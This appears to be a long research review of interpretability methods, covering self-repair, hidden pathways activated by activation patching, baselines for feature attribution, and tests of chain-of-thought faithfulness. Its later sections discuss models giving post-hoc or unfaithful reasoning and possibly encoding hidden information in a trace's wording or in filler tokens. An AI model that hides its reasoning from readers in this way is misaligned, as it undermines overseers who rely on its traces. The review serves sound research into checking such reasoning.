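The GPT-2 test used the circuit in which researchers first noticed self-repair. Seven of the ten later heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, all with negative slopes. Five of the seven were heads that Kevin Wang and colleagues had labeled as backups. A negative slope shows that a head already gives less support when the name movers' signal is strong, so we don't need a special emergency mechanism to explain its extra support after an ablation. The slope alone doesn't show that the head opposes the right answer in the intact model, because own may be large enough to keep E positive.

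The evidence is convincing for these directions but covers a narrow range of behavior. The main experiments use one task with the verdict at one token, and the team chose directions that visibly promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". The law holds only for doses between −1 and +1. Below −1 the response levels off, so the law can't reliably predict the effect of a zero or mean ablation that falls in that range. The team also doesn't rule out components that really switch on only after an ablation.

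The rescaling result also differs from Rushing and Nanda's. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation the team checked, compared with possibly 30% in the earlier work. The difference in interventions may account for some of the gap, since giving the core its opposite-class value may not shrink the residual stream the way removing a head does.

### The right output through the wrong pathway

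Self-repair makes the output change too little. An intervention can also change the output by exactly the expected amount, but through a pathway that is inactive in normal use. Grant and colleagues show how this can happen after a distribution shift, using a small network that sums the outputs of three units and chooses class A if the total is above zero. Each unit outputs zero unless its weighted input is positive. To switch the network's choice from class B to class A, the experimenter adds the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

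| Input to the units | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shifted B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network now classifies both shifted inputs as class A, so the intervention looks like a success. But it classifies (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) as class A entirely because of unit 3, which none of the natural inputs activate. The result therefore provides no evidence about how the network normally recognizes class A.

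Other shifts are harmless. If later layers use only the sign of a number, changing it from 2 to 9 won't affect anything, even if 9 never occurs alongside the model's other values. Even unit 3 is a problem only if the goal is to learn how the network normally works rather than just to control its output.

Testing the output in one context may not reveal the harm. In an extended version of the example, the first shifted input produces class A when a context signal is below 0.75 and an unrelated class C when it is above 0.75, whereas a natural input would not produce class C until the signal reached 1. Grant and colleagues also trained interventions to stay closer to normal states, which reduced the shift in a Llama-based model without reducing the success rate. They caution that a smaller shift does not guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive.

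### The dispute over subspace patching

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already raised this problem for a method that patches only one direction in a component's activations. Their simplest network copies its input x to the output through three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 2 × unit 2 + unit 3

Unit 1 varies with x but isn't connected to the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always 0. Only unit 3 carries the signal from x to the output.

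Suppose x is 1, and the experimenter patches the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally, using its value from an input of 5. The patch raises the sum of the two units from 1 to 5 and splits the increase evenly between them. The units go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching unit 3 would have produced the same output, but here unit 3 hasn't changed. Unit 1 supplied the information about the new input, and the patch carried it to unit 2, which the network never uses.

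Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 using distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction so that patching it produces the desired answer. They looked for the signal that records which of the two names comes first. Patching the learned direction in one MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the layer's entire activation increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, the 46.7% fell to 13.5%. They call this an interpretability illusion. Under the same test, the effect of a direction learned in the residual stream fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

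Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and say such cases reflect how networks spread information across units. They also argue that the test would rule out genuine pathways. In the small network, patching unit 3 from 1 to 5 gives an output of 5. When they remove the part of that direction that has no effect on the output, the patch gives only 1.8.

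The earlier result of 1.8 depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than length one. When Makelov and colleagues rescale it, the units become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5 again. But the illusory direction leaves the same remainder, so it passes too, and the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues say the distinction is artificial in their small example, because rotating the coordinates of the hidden layer makes the two directions swap roles.

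The GPT-2 result is therefore more important. The patch in the MLP layer made the model choose the other name only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. They add that a 50% fall in preference can be trivial, as when the probability of the right name goes from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components contribute to the name-order signal, so one of them can matter without changing the final choice. Both groups conclude that this MLP layer carries little of that signal, but they disagree about what the learned direction's effect means.

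Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that if a network's response is approximately linear, the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole. Patching one part can then have a larger effect than patching the whole only if patching the rest has an opposite effect. In the GPT-2 case, the rest of the layer would have to contribute about −55% to bring the effect from 46.7% down to −8%.

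They then tested whether the excess came from the network or from the training goal. In one small Qwen model, a direction trained in the usual way changed the verdict on movie reviews three times as much as replacing the entire final state. The usual goal keeps rewarding larger effects. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole state, most of the excess disappeared, and this held across fourteen models. A learned direction's having a larger effect than replacing the whole state is therefore weak evidence that the direction has isolated what the model uses.

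### Planting a known hidden pathway

In a real model, nobody knows for certain which successful interventions work through a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore added hidden pathways to GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway stays inactive unless a quantity inside the model exceeds the highest level it reached on any test prompt, so the model's normal answers to those prompts don't change. An intervention can still activate the pathway. Liu and Chen then disable the pathway and repeat the intervention. If the answer flips, the original success depended on the planted pathway.

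They ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet" and choosing "he" or "she". Their detector limits each later MLP neuron to the range it normally has when the model gives the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference disappears. A refined version first moves the neurons' combined activity closer to normal patterns. The table shows how well each measure separated successes through the planted pathway from genuine ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

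| Measure | Pathways that push single neurons out of range | Pathways that keep every neuron in range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the nearest normal state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Detector with range limits | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Refined detector | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from normal states was often worse than chance at telling planted pathways from genuine successes. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the answer, while genuine successes often need a larger one. The detector did much better when single neurons left their usual range, but Liu and Chen designed those pathways to be visible to it and treat the scores as an upper bound. Detecting pathways that work through unusual combinations of normal values remains an unsolved problem. On the pronoun task in Qwen, no measure was reliably better than chance.

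Distributed alignment search tended to find the planted pathways. When the pathways were the visible kind, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied on them. On the "is" or "are" task, where the model's own signal is strong, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but reached 76% in Qwen. In GPT-2, penalizing unusual activity in later layers cut the share on the pronoun task from nearly 100% to under 5%.

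Hidden pathways could still be rare in unaltered models. When Liu and Chen ran standard interventions on the original models, at most 0.8% of successes in any test depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. The main exception was Qwen, where about 30% of successes on the "is" or "are" task looked suspicious when they barred the search from the most obvious directions.

The low figure is good evidence only against visible pathways. In the altered models, the same check detected 80% to 94% of the successes that used visible pathways, but no more than 2.6% of those that used in-range ones. The suspicious cases in Qwen are also uncertain, because limiting neurons can cause later layers to compensate, so the detector's estimate of how much a decision depended on those neurons may be wrong.

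## Why does it matter that the altered input is unnatural?

A classifier labels "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive. When an experimenter deletes only "gorgeous", the model's confidence falls. The same input always gives the same output, so the deletion must have caused the fall. This reasoning holds even if the remaining text is gibberish, so objections to unnatural inputs can seem irrelevant.

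Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, put this objection in causal terms. They argue that a model's inputs cause its output, regardless of how the things those inputs describe are related. An experimenter who sets one input should therefore let the others keep their usual distribution, without adjusting them to match.

Their example is a model with two inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores x₂. In the data, x₁ and x₂ are either both 0 or both 1, with equal chance. If we hide x₁ and replace it with a value that occurs with x₂ in the data, that value always equals x₂, so x₂ appears to control the output. The Shapley value, a standard formula that averages a feature's contribution over every order of adding the features, then gives x₂ half the credit. If we instead draw x₁ at random, regardless of x₂, the average output is ½ for either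 value of x₂. The Shapley value then correctly gives x₂ no credit, even though the random draws produce pairs such as (1, 0) that never occur in the data.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) found that using random draws had a practical benefit in a model of loan default. Changing applicants' details lowered their predicted risk much more when the changes were guided by scores based on random draws than by scores based on natural replacements.

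### What the objection leaves out

Suppose a second model is g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂). In the data x₁ equals x₂, so the term in brackets is zero and g gives the same outputs as f. But if we keep x₁ at 1 and change x₂ from 1 to 0, g jumps from 1 to 11. The edit caused the jump, but someone who reported that x₂ has a huge effect would be describing behavior that no user of the model will ever see.

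In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) point out that anyone can add such a term to a model whose inputs obey a constraint. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned a copy with a penalty for depending on sex. The two models made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. When they spliced together features from different people, the measured importance of sex in the copy was zero. When they used replacements that fitted the remaining features, the explanations for the two models were similar.

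Which result is right depends on the question. Zero is correct if we want to know whether the copy reads the input labeled "sex". But it would mislead someone checking for discrimination, because the copy's predictions hardly changed. Other features presumably carry much of the same information.

Frye and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer, using outliers with 20 features, the first five of which contradicted the other fifteen. Explanations based on spliced inputs failed to rank those five highest in a quarter of cases when the data had little noise, and in two thirds of cases at the highest noise level. Splicing also creates contradictions, so the detector was often reacting to outliers that the method had created.

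### Removing and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) had already raised this problem for images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. If a model's accuracy falls after an experimenter blanks out part of a picture, the model may have lost useful information, or the altered picture may lie outside its training distribution. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, with a constant color. The accuracy of a network trained on the unaltered images fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images with the same damage reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was evidently still there, but the original network could not use it in that form.

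Their remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". A method for explaining the model ranks the pixels by importance. The researchers remove the top-ranked fraction from both training and test images, train a new network from scratch, and measure its accuracy. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall faster than it does after random removal.

One test used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and a ranking that wrongly put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the uninformative features were removed, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones remained. On real photographs, three popular ranking methods that had looked effective without retraining did no better than random removal with retraining.

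But the retrained network is a different model. Suppose two features are identical and the original model uses only the first. If we remove the first and retrain, the new model can learn to use the second, so ROAR would show no loss in accuracy even though the original model relied completely on the removed feature. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the problem with redundant features. They argue that when accuracy does drop, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. That seems reasonable as a rule of thumb, but strictly the drop measures how much worse a new network performs when trained without those inputs.

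Later work found more faults in ROAR. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, object that it takes a lot of computation and can leak the correct label into the altered data. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent bias linked to how blurry an explanation is.

### What readers expect an explanation to tell them

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) think that Hooker and colleagues misdescribed the problem. They say there is "no ambiguity" about why a single trained model's confidence dropped, because replacing the features changed the prediction. The altered input would be familiar only to a model with different training. They still argue that the explanations are misleading.

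People who read that a word was "important" expect to learn how the model came to treat that word as evidence. The score meets this expectation if it reflects what the model learned from data. But when an input is unlike the training data, that data does little to determine the model's response, which depends more on the random numbers that initialized the weights and on the model prior, roughly the assumptions built in by the designer's choices. Hase and colleagues call explanations based on such inputs "socially misaligned" because they convey a different kind of information than readers expect.

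Their example uses BERT, a language model that learned partly by filling in blanks marked with a MASK token. Someone trains BERT to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, then measures each word's importance by replacing it with MASK. Every altered input is then just MASK. That token appeared in BERT's original training data, but never with a sentiment label, so nothing in the dictionary determines whether BERT should classify it as positive.

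Suppose two copies of the model, trained from different random seeds, both give "delightful" a 95% chance of being positive, but one gives MASK a 50% chance and the other gives it 90%. The importance of "delightful" would be 45 points in the first copy and 5 in the second, even if both copies give the same probabilities for every real word.

The example is convincing because the replacement leaves nothing else in the input. In a longer text, the remaining words still constrain the prediction, so the arbitrary part may be much smaller. Hase and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how much a word's importance varies from seed to seed.

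### Comparing replacements for words

They did compare five ways of removing words:

| Replacement function | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Attention Mask | The word keeps its place, but no other position can draw on it |
| MASK Token | The special token stands in for the word |
| Slice Out | The word disappears and the text closes up |
| Zero Vector | Zeros replace the numbers that represent the word |
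| Marginalize | Another model fills the gap with likely words, and the predictions are averaged |

The researchers trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, on two tasks: judging how two sentences relate logically (SNLI) and classifying movie reviews (SST-2). They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens. All the removal methods took out the same amount of text, so they took a larger fall in accuracy as a sign that the input was less familiar.

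Attention Mask and MASK Token did best. The better of the two beat the third-best method by a maximum of 1.6 to 5.5 points, depending on the model and task. Zero Vector was up to 10.45 points worse than MASK Token for BERT on movie reviews.

Marginalize was often more than 10 points behind the best method, surprisingly, since it was the only one that filled the gaps with likely words. One possible reason is spoofing, because a likely word can still be false evidence. The comparison was also uneven, because Marginalize was so slow that the researchers made only one attempt per text. For the other methods, they altered each text in ten random ways and took the majority verdict. The result is therefore weak evidence against natural replacements.

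### Counterfactual Training

Hase and colleagues address this problem by making altered inputs familiar to the model. In Counterfactual Training, every training batch also contains a damaged copy of each text, which keeps the label but only 5% to 50% of the tokens. The model learns to predict the label as well as it can from the remaining tokens. Unlike in ROAR, the same model does the task and undergoes the tests.

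For BERT on SNLI, Counterfactual Training raised accuracy on damaged inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost erased the differences between the replacement functions. The cost on intact text was small. These are the accuracies on six datasets, in percent:

| Dataset | Standard training | Counterfactual Training |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 85.84 | 85.08 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 74.16 | 73.76 |
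| FEVER (fact checking) | 89.66 | 89.72 |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 58.81 | 57.35 |
| SST-2 (movie reviews) | 92.89 | 92.43 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 68.96 | 67.76 |

The average loss is 0.7 points. Each figure comes from the best of ten trained copies, and every individual difference is within the margin of error.

The explanations changed far more than the accuracy did. One test used random search to find a few words that would preserve the model's confidence on their own. On SNLI, the standard model was on average 1.5 points more confident with those words than with the whole text, while the counterfactually trained model was 15.4 points less confident. In the reverse test on BoolQ, removing the selected words lowered the standard model's confidence by 55.8 points and the counterfactually trained model's by 31.6. Hase and colleagues conclude that high scores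 are easy to get with unfamiliar inputs, because a search can find odd fragments that push the model's confidence to 0 or 1.

This is probably part of the explanation, but the comparison is again between two models. Training on fragments teaches a model to guess from fragments, so it may also change which words the model relies on in full sentences. Studying a counterfactually trained copy therefore can't settle how a model already in use works. The damaged training texts also had words missing at random, whereas an explanation method removes words selectively. The researchers briefly tried training on real explanations, but it took a lot of computation and the results were mixed.

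### Later tests

These results date from 2021 and concern small classifiers. Madsen and colleagues extended the approach to 16 datasets, masking anywhere from none to all of the tokens in half of each batch and leaving the other half intact. They also added a statistical test for whether a masked input produces unusual activations inside the model. The test can detect unusual inputs but, as they note, can never prove that an input is in distribution.

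Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, correct the model's outputs without changing the model. In their example, blacking out irrelevant parts of a brain scan changed the diagnosis from "tumor" to "healthy", even though the tumor was still visible. They trained a simple linear adjustment to make the model's predictions on altered inputs match its predictions on intact ones. This reduced the distortion for medical images, text and tables, and often worked as well as retraining. Much of the distortion may therefore be a consistent bias toward one answer. However, the resulting explanation describes the model and the correction together, rather than the model alone.

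The way words are removed still matters for larger language models. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested seven models with up to eight billion parameters. They kept the 20% of words with the highest attention weights, either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other texts, and compared the result with keeping random words. In 5 of 28 cases, switching between deletion and replacement changed whether the explanation counted as better than random. For Llama 3.2 on one task, the high-attention words beat random ones 86.4% of the time under deletion but only 42.6% under replacement. For Qwen on the same task, the figures were 77.3% and 77.5%.

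Basu and Chakraborty reasonably treat agreement between the two methods as stronger evidence. They also present the borrowed words as the more natural option, but in their example those words turn the movie review into "gorgeous a seductive an". When the methods disagree, it isn't clear that either shows how the model handles ordinary text.

Chat models can also react to the strangeness of the altered text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that unnatural text may trigger a refusal, which changes the output for reasons unrelated to the missing words. The output can also stay the same because the model ignores the text and answers from what it learned in training.

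### Which baseline supports which claim?

"Deleting this word lowers this model's confidence by 20 points" is a claim about a specific intervention. Any baseline, however unnatural, can support such a claim as long as the researcher specifies it. Deleting random words for comparison then shows whether deleting this word has a larger effect than damaging the input in general.

The claim that a model normally relies on a word is about normal operation, so testing it requires a replacement that could plausibly have appeared in the same place but differs in the content under test. The effect should hold for more than one such replacement. The researcher also has to check that the replacement doesn't restore the removed information, as happened when x₂ supplied the missing x₁.

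Sometimes no natural replacement can show which value a model uses. A model that returns x₁ and a model that returns x₂ agree on all the natural data, and only an unnatural pair such as (1, 0) can tell them apart. The researcher then has to use the unnatural input and argue separately that the model processes it in the usual way. Measuring how unnatural the input is won't be enough, since Liu and Chen found that distance from normal states was a poor predictor of which successes were genuine. The false "20 percent" in the trace about the Huhulians raises the same difficulty.

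## What did the first edits to chains of thought measure?

Cutting a sentence out of a model's reasoning, like cutting a word out of a movie review, may leave text unlike anything the model normally continues from. Lanham and colleagues edited reasoning systematically in 2023, in the study that included the Huhulian problem. Researchers still use their tests. For example, *CASE* (2026) presents a method for making traces more faithful and scores its results by truncating the traces and by replacing them with dots.

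Most of the 2023 experiments used a model with 175 billion parameters, trained with human feedback to be a helpful assistant. It answered multiple-choice questions from eight collections, including grade-school science (ARC), algebra word problems (AQuA) and logic questions from China's civil service exam (LogiQA). For each question, the researchers sampled 100 traces, which averaged four sentences. After each trace, they asked for the single most likely answer and recorded the probability of each answer letter.

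The researchers wanted to rule out three ways a chain of thought could mislead readers. The model might have settled on an answer before it finished reasoning, which they call post-hoc reasoning. The extra tokens might give it room for calculations it doesn't write down. Or the wording might carry information a human reader wouldn't notice.

| Test | Replacement | Can the model go on reasoning? | Hypothesis |
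|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Nothing: the trace stops after a chosen sentence | No | The reasoning is post-hoc |
| Adding mistakes | A wrong version of one sentence, written by another model | Yes | The reasoning is post-hoc |
| Paraphrasing | A reworded version of the opening sentences | Yes | The wording carries hidden information |
| Filler tokens | Dots in place of the whole trace | No | Extra computation improves the answer, whatever the text says |

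### Area over the curve

For early answering, the researchers cut each trace after every sentence, starting with an empty trace, and checked whether the model gave the same answer as with the full trace. If m(t) is the share of matching answers when the model sees a fraction t of the trace, then

AOC = ∫₀¹ (1 − m(t)) dt

The AOC, or "area over the curve", is the area between the curve of m and the line at 100%. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) approximates it by averaging neighboring points. Suppose that for four-sentence traces the match rates are 40%, 50%, 60%, 80% and 100% as the model sees zero to four sentences. The gaps to 100% are 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The averages of neighboring gaps are 0.55, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.1, and the AOC is a quarter of their sum, or 0.35. A higher AOC means the model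 needed more of the trace to reach its final answer.

For the mistakes test, t is the fraction of the trace before the mistake. In both tests, Lanham and colleagues calculated an AOC for each trace length and weighted it by how common that length was.

| Task | AOC, early answering | AOC, adding mistakes | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
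| LogiQA | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The trace changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on OpenBookQA and the two ARC tasks. Cutting the trace and corrupting it rank the tasks almost identically, which suggests that the ranking doesn't depend much on the choice of test.

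On every task, adding mistakes gave a higher area over the curve (AOC) than truncation. One likely reason is spoofing by the false sentence. Another is that the model writes new text after the mistake. Two unedited traces for the same question sometimes end in different answers, and the AOC does not subtract that variation. The truncation curve also has to reach 100% at its right-hand end, because the full trace always matches itself, whereas a mistake in the last sentence can still change the answer.

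Lanham and colleagues were surprised that AOC was so weakly related to how much the trace improved accuracy. LogiQA has the second-highest AOC, but the trace added only about one point to accuracy. Answers can depend on the trace without becoming more accurate overall if it turns about as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right.

### Forcing an answer or letting the model finish

Suppose we cut off the Huhulian trace just before the multiplication. If the model has to answer at once, it must work out 0.24 × 0.3 without writing the step out. If it fails, the answer changes, and under this test that counts as reliance on the missing sentence. But if we let the model continue, it will probably write the multiplication itself and arrive at 7.2 percent.

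With q for the question, p for the part of the trace we keep, r for a possible continuation and a for the answer, the two procedures measure different probabilities:

forced answer: P(a | q, p)

finished reasoning: Σ P(r | q, p) × P(a | q, p, r), summed over all continuations r

The probability of an answer when the model is forced to give one immediately depends on how much of the work it has already done, while the probability after it finishes reasoning depends on where the kept text tends to lead. An opening sentence that chooses a method may almost guarantee the final answer, even though the model can't yet give that answer when forced. Measuring that influence requires sampling many continuations, as *Thought Anchors* (2025) does with 100 per sentence. The model may also be right when forced and then reason its way to a wrong answer, which would help to explain why accuracy on HellaSwag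 fell from 71% to 66% with a reasoning trace.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that truncating a model's reasoning and inserting mistakes into it can give different results. When the model wrote its reasoning as a series of subquestions and answers instead of an ordinary trace, its sensitivity to truncation barely rose, from 10.8 to 11.7 on a scale of 0 to 100. But inserting a mistake and letting the model continue changed 28.7% of its answers, compared with 9.6% for ordinary traces. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes truncation as testing whether the model needs its trace, and inserted mistakes as testing whether a wrong trace constrains what follows.

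*Drop the Act* (2026) looks for the earliest step at which a forced answer is correct and classes everything after it as "performative". It treats whether the written steps cause the model's computation as a separate question. This distinction is sensible, because a model that could have answered after step three may still use step six to produce its answer when it isn't forced to answer early.

Researchers disagree about how natural a truncated trace is. *LIFT* (2025) measures the effect of truncation by the drop in the answer's log-probability. It uses truncation as a check on tests that insert text, because truncation leaves no unnatural step for later text to clash with. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, object that a truncated explanation can be incomplete or nonsensical, so a change in the prediction may show only that the model is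 sensitive to unfamiliar input. Both points seem right, because when the cut falls between sentences, the model wrote every word that remains but would not normally have stopped there. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) adds that asking for only the answer may also change how the model handles the question.

Each of the four replacements can make the trace look more or less important than it is:

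| Test | How it could overstate reliance on the trace | How it could hide reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | The sudden demand for an answer disturbs the model | The model works the answer out another way when it has to |
| Adding mistakes | The false sentence misleads a model that had no need of the true one | The model notices the mistake and corrects it |
| Paraphrasing | The rewording loses a fact, so the original wording seems to matter | The model restores the lost information as it continues |
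| Filler tokens | The strange text disturbs the model | The model uses the dots for calculations it would normally write down |

The mistakes test can also miss an effect because the questions are multiple-choice. If the false sentence had put the share of Huhulian owners with four televisions at 23 percent instead of 24, the result would have been 6.9 percent. The nearest option is 7.2, and Lanham and colleagues noticed that the model often picks the nearest option when its own result isn't listed. The answer would then stay the same even though the model had used the false number. Some edits may also not have added a plausible mistake, since the researchers judged that their procedure produced one at least 80 percent of the time.

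### Dots and paraphrases

The filler test extended an experiment that Jason Wei and colleagues had run in 2022. Lanham and colleagues replaced the trace with strings of "...", ranging from no tokens to the length of the longest trace for the question. The dots didn't raise accuracy on any task. Accuracy fell slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, and the researchers suggested that such sequences may be outside the model's training distribution. They concluded that extra computation alone does not explain why traces help.

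Their remark about unfamiliar text weakens that conclusion somewhat, because the dots could have disturbed the model enough to cancel out a small benefit from the extra computation. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) found that filler can match written reasoning on certain tasks, and warned that larger models might benefit from filler even though models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did not.

That result did not carry over to the models in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025), which had to answer math problems without any written reasoning. Counting from 1 to 300 before the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition problems. On generated arithmetic, counting to 100 raised it from 46.8% to 58.7%. The same filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the arithmetic from 53.2% to 31.8%, but repeating the problem ten times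 raised it to 68.3%. Since Gemini could benefit from a longer input, something about the filler itself must have lowered its accuracy.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examined what happens inside two open models when they are given filler, such as dots. With filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations rose from 31% to 61%. On a simpler addition task, dots, numbers in order and letters in order helped about equally, while scrambled sequences helped less. The researchers then copied the stored activations at the dots from the model's run on one question into its run on another. The first question's answer rose from about 96th place to 11th among the model's candidates for the next token. The activations at the dots therefore held information about the question, and the model used it.

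This makes filler a poor stand-in for "no reasoning" in recent models. The filler score in *CASE* is the share of answers that change when dots replace the trace. If a model can do the same calculation over the dots, its answers will stay the same and the score will be low, as if the model ignored its trace. If the dots confuse the model, the score will be high, as if it relied heavily on the trace. Reporting the accuracy with no trace next to the accuracy with filler, as Lanham and colleagues did, partly addresses this problem.

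In the paraphrasing test, another model reworded the beginning of the trace without seeing the question, so that it couldn't add hints about the answer. The original model then wrote the rest. Lanham and colleagues didn't paraphrase whole traces because the last sentences nearly always state the answer, and a good paraphrase would repeat it. Accuracy stayed close to its original level on almost all tasks.

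The study also measured how often the model reached its original answer. If the wording had carried a hidden message, paraphrasing more of the trace should not have made the model give that answer more often. Instead, agreement rose smoothly on most tasks as the model received more paraphrased text. This is good evidence that a message hidden in the wording was not an important source of the accuracy gain in this model. It doesn't rule out a message that survives paraphrasing, such as one encoded in the order of the facts.

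### Do the scores just track accuracy?

A model that is right 96% of the time both with and without a trace can change its answer on at most 8% of questions, because it is wrong on only 4% in each condition. ARC Easy therefore could not have had a high score at the left end of its curve, however the model used its trace. In Lanham and colleagues' results, ranking the tasks from highest to lowest AOC gives nearly the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest accuracy without a trace. The one exception is TruthfulQA, which is out of place by 0.01.

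To compare models, Lanham and colleagues used a simpler measure, the share of answers that are the same with and without a reasoning trace. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. They took this as a sign that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three families of open models. They noticed that weak models often have a favorite answer letter. A model that picks A regardless of the question will give the same answer with and without a trace, and will look unfaithful for a trivial reason. To correct for this, they shuffled the answer options and measured how often the model still picked the same letter:

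normalized score = (share of same answers with and without a trace) / (share of same letters after shuffling)

Before the correction, the score had almost no linear relationship with accuracy (R² = 0.025). Afterwards, R² was 0.74, and more accurate models scored as less faithful. Bentham and colleagues reject the idea that greater accuracy automatically makes a model's reasoning less faithful, and they caution against using this score to measure faithfulness.

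Part of that correlation probably comes from the correction. With four options per question, a model that always picks A still picks A after the shuffle, so the denominator is 1 and its score stays the same. A model that always finds the right option picks the same letter only when that option stays in place, about a quarter of the time, so the correction multiplies its score by four. The 0.74 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though accuracy limits how many answers can change with or without the correction.

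Bentham and colleagues also tested only the comparison with and without a trace. They did not repeat the tests that truncated the trace, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it. A model that gets better at a task needs the trace less, so we should expect its answers with and without a trace to match more often. The correlation is mainly a problem for anyone who reads the score as a measure of faithfulness or causal use. A model that can solve a problem by itself may still take its answer from the trace when there is one, just as the output in the redundancy example stayed the same when either of two equal components was missing.

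Comparing traces with the same outcome can partly separate faithfulness from accuracy. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) tested automatic metrics against traces that people had labeled faithful or unfaithful. It scored each metric on how well it separated the two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A predictor that used only whether the answer was wrong scored 0.696, at least as high as any of the purpose-built metrics. Among correct answers, the metrics scored 0.63 to 0.67, so they carried some information beyond accuracy. Among wrong answers, which included most of the unfaithful traces, no metric was detectably better than chance. These results depend on human labels, and the labelers could not see the model's computation.

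### Do the tests only measure consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that none of these tests measures faithfulness, because they compare outputs with other outputs without examining how the model produced them. A model's explanations and answers could agree even if different internal processes produced them. They also point out that when the trace hardly improves accuracy, an answer that stays the same after a mistake is added to the trace may mean only that the model relied on the question.

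Tests on eleven open models produced widely different verdicts. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-2 counted as faithful in 0% of cases under early answering, filler and added mistakes, but in 100% of cases under paraphrasing. GPT-2 never changed its answer, which the first three tests treat as a sign of unfaithfulness and the paraphrasing test treats as a sign of faithfulness. It was only slightly better than guessing on this task, so there may have been little reasoning to be faithful to.

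The objection is right about faithfulness, and Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way of knowing the model's real reasoning. But the term "consistency" understates the significance of a changed answer, because a change beyond ordinary sampling variation is evidence that the edit caused it. Different verdicts are also less troubling when the tests address different hypotheses, since a model can depend on the content of its trace but not on the wording.

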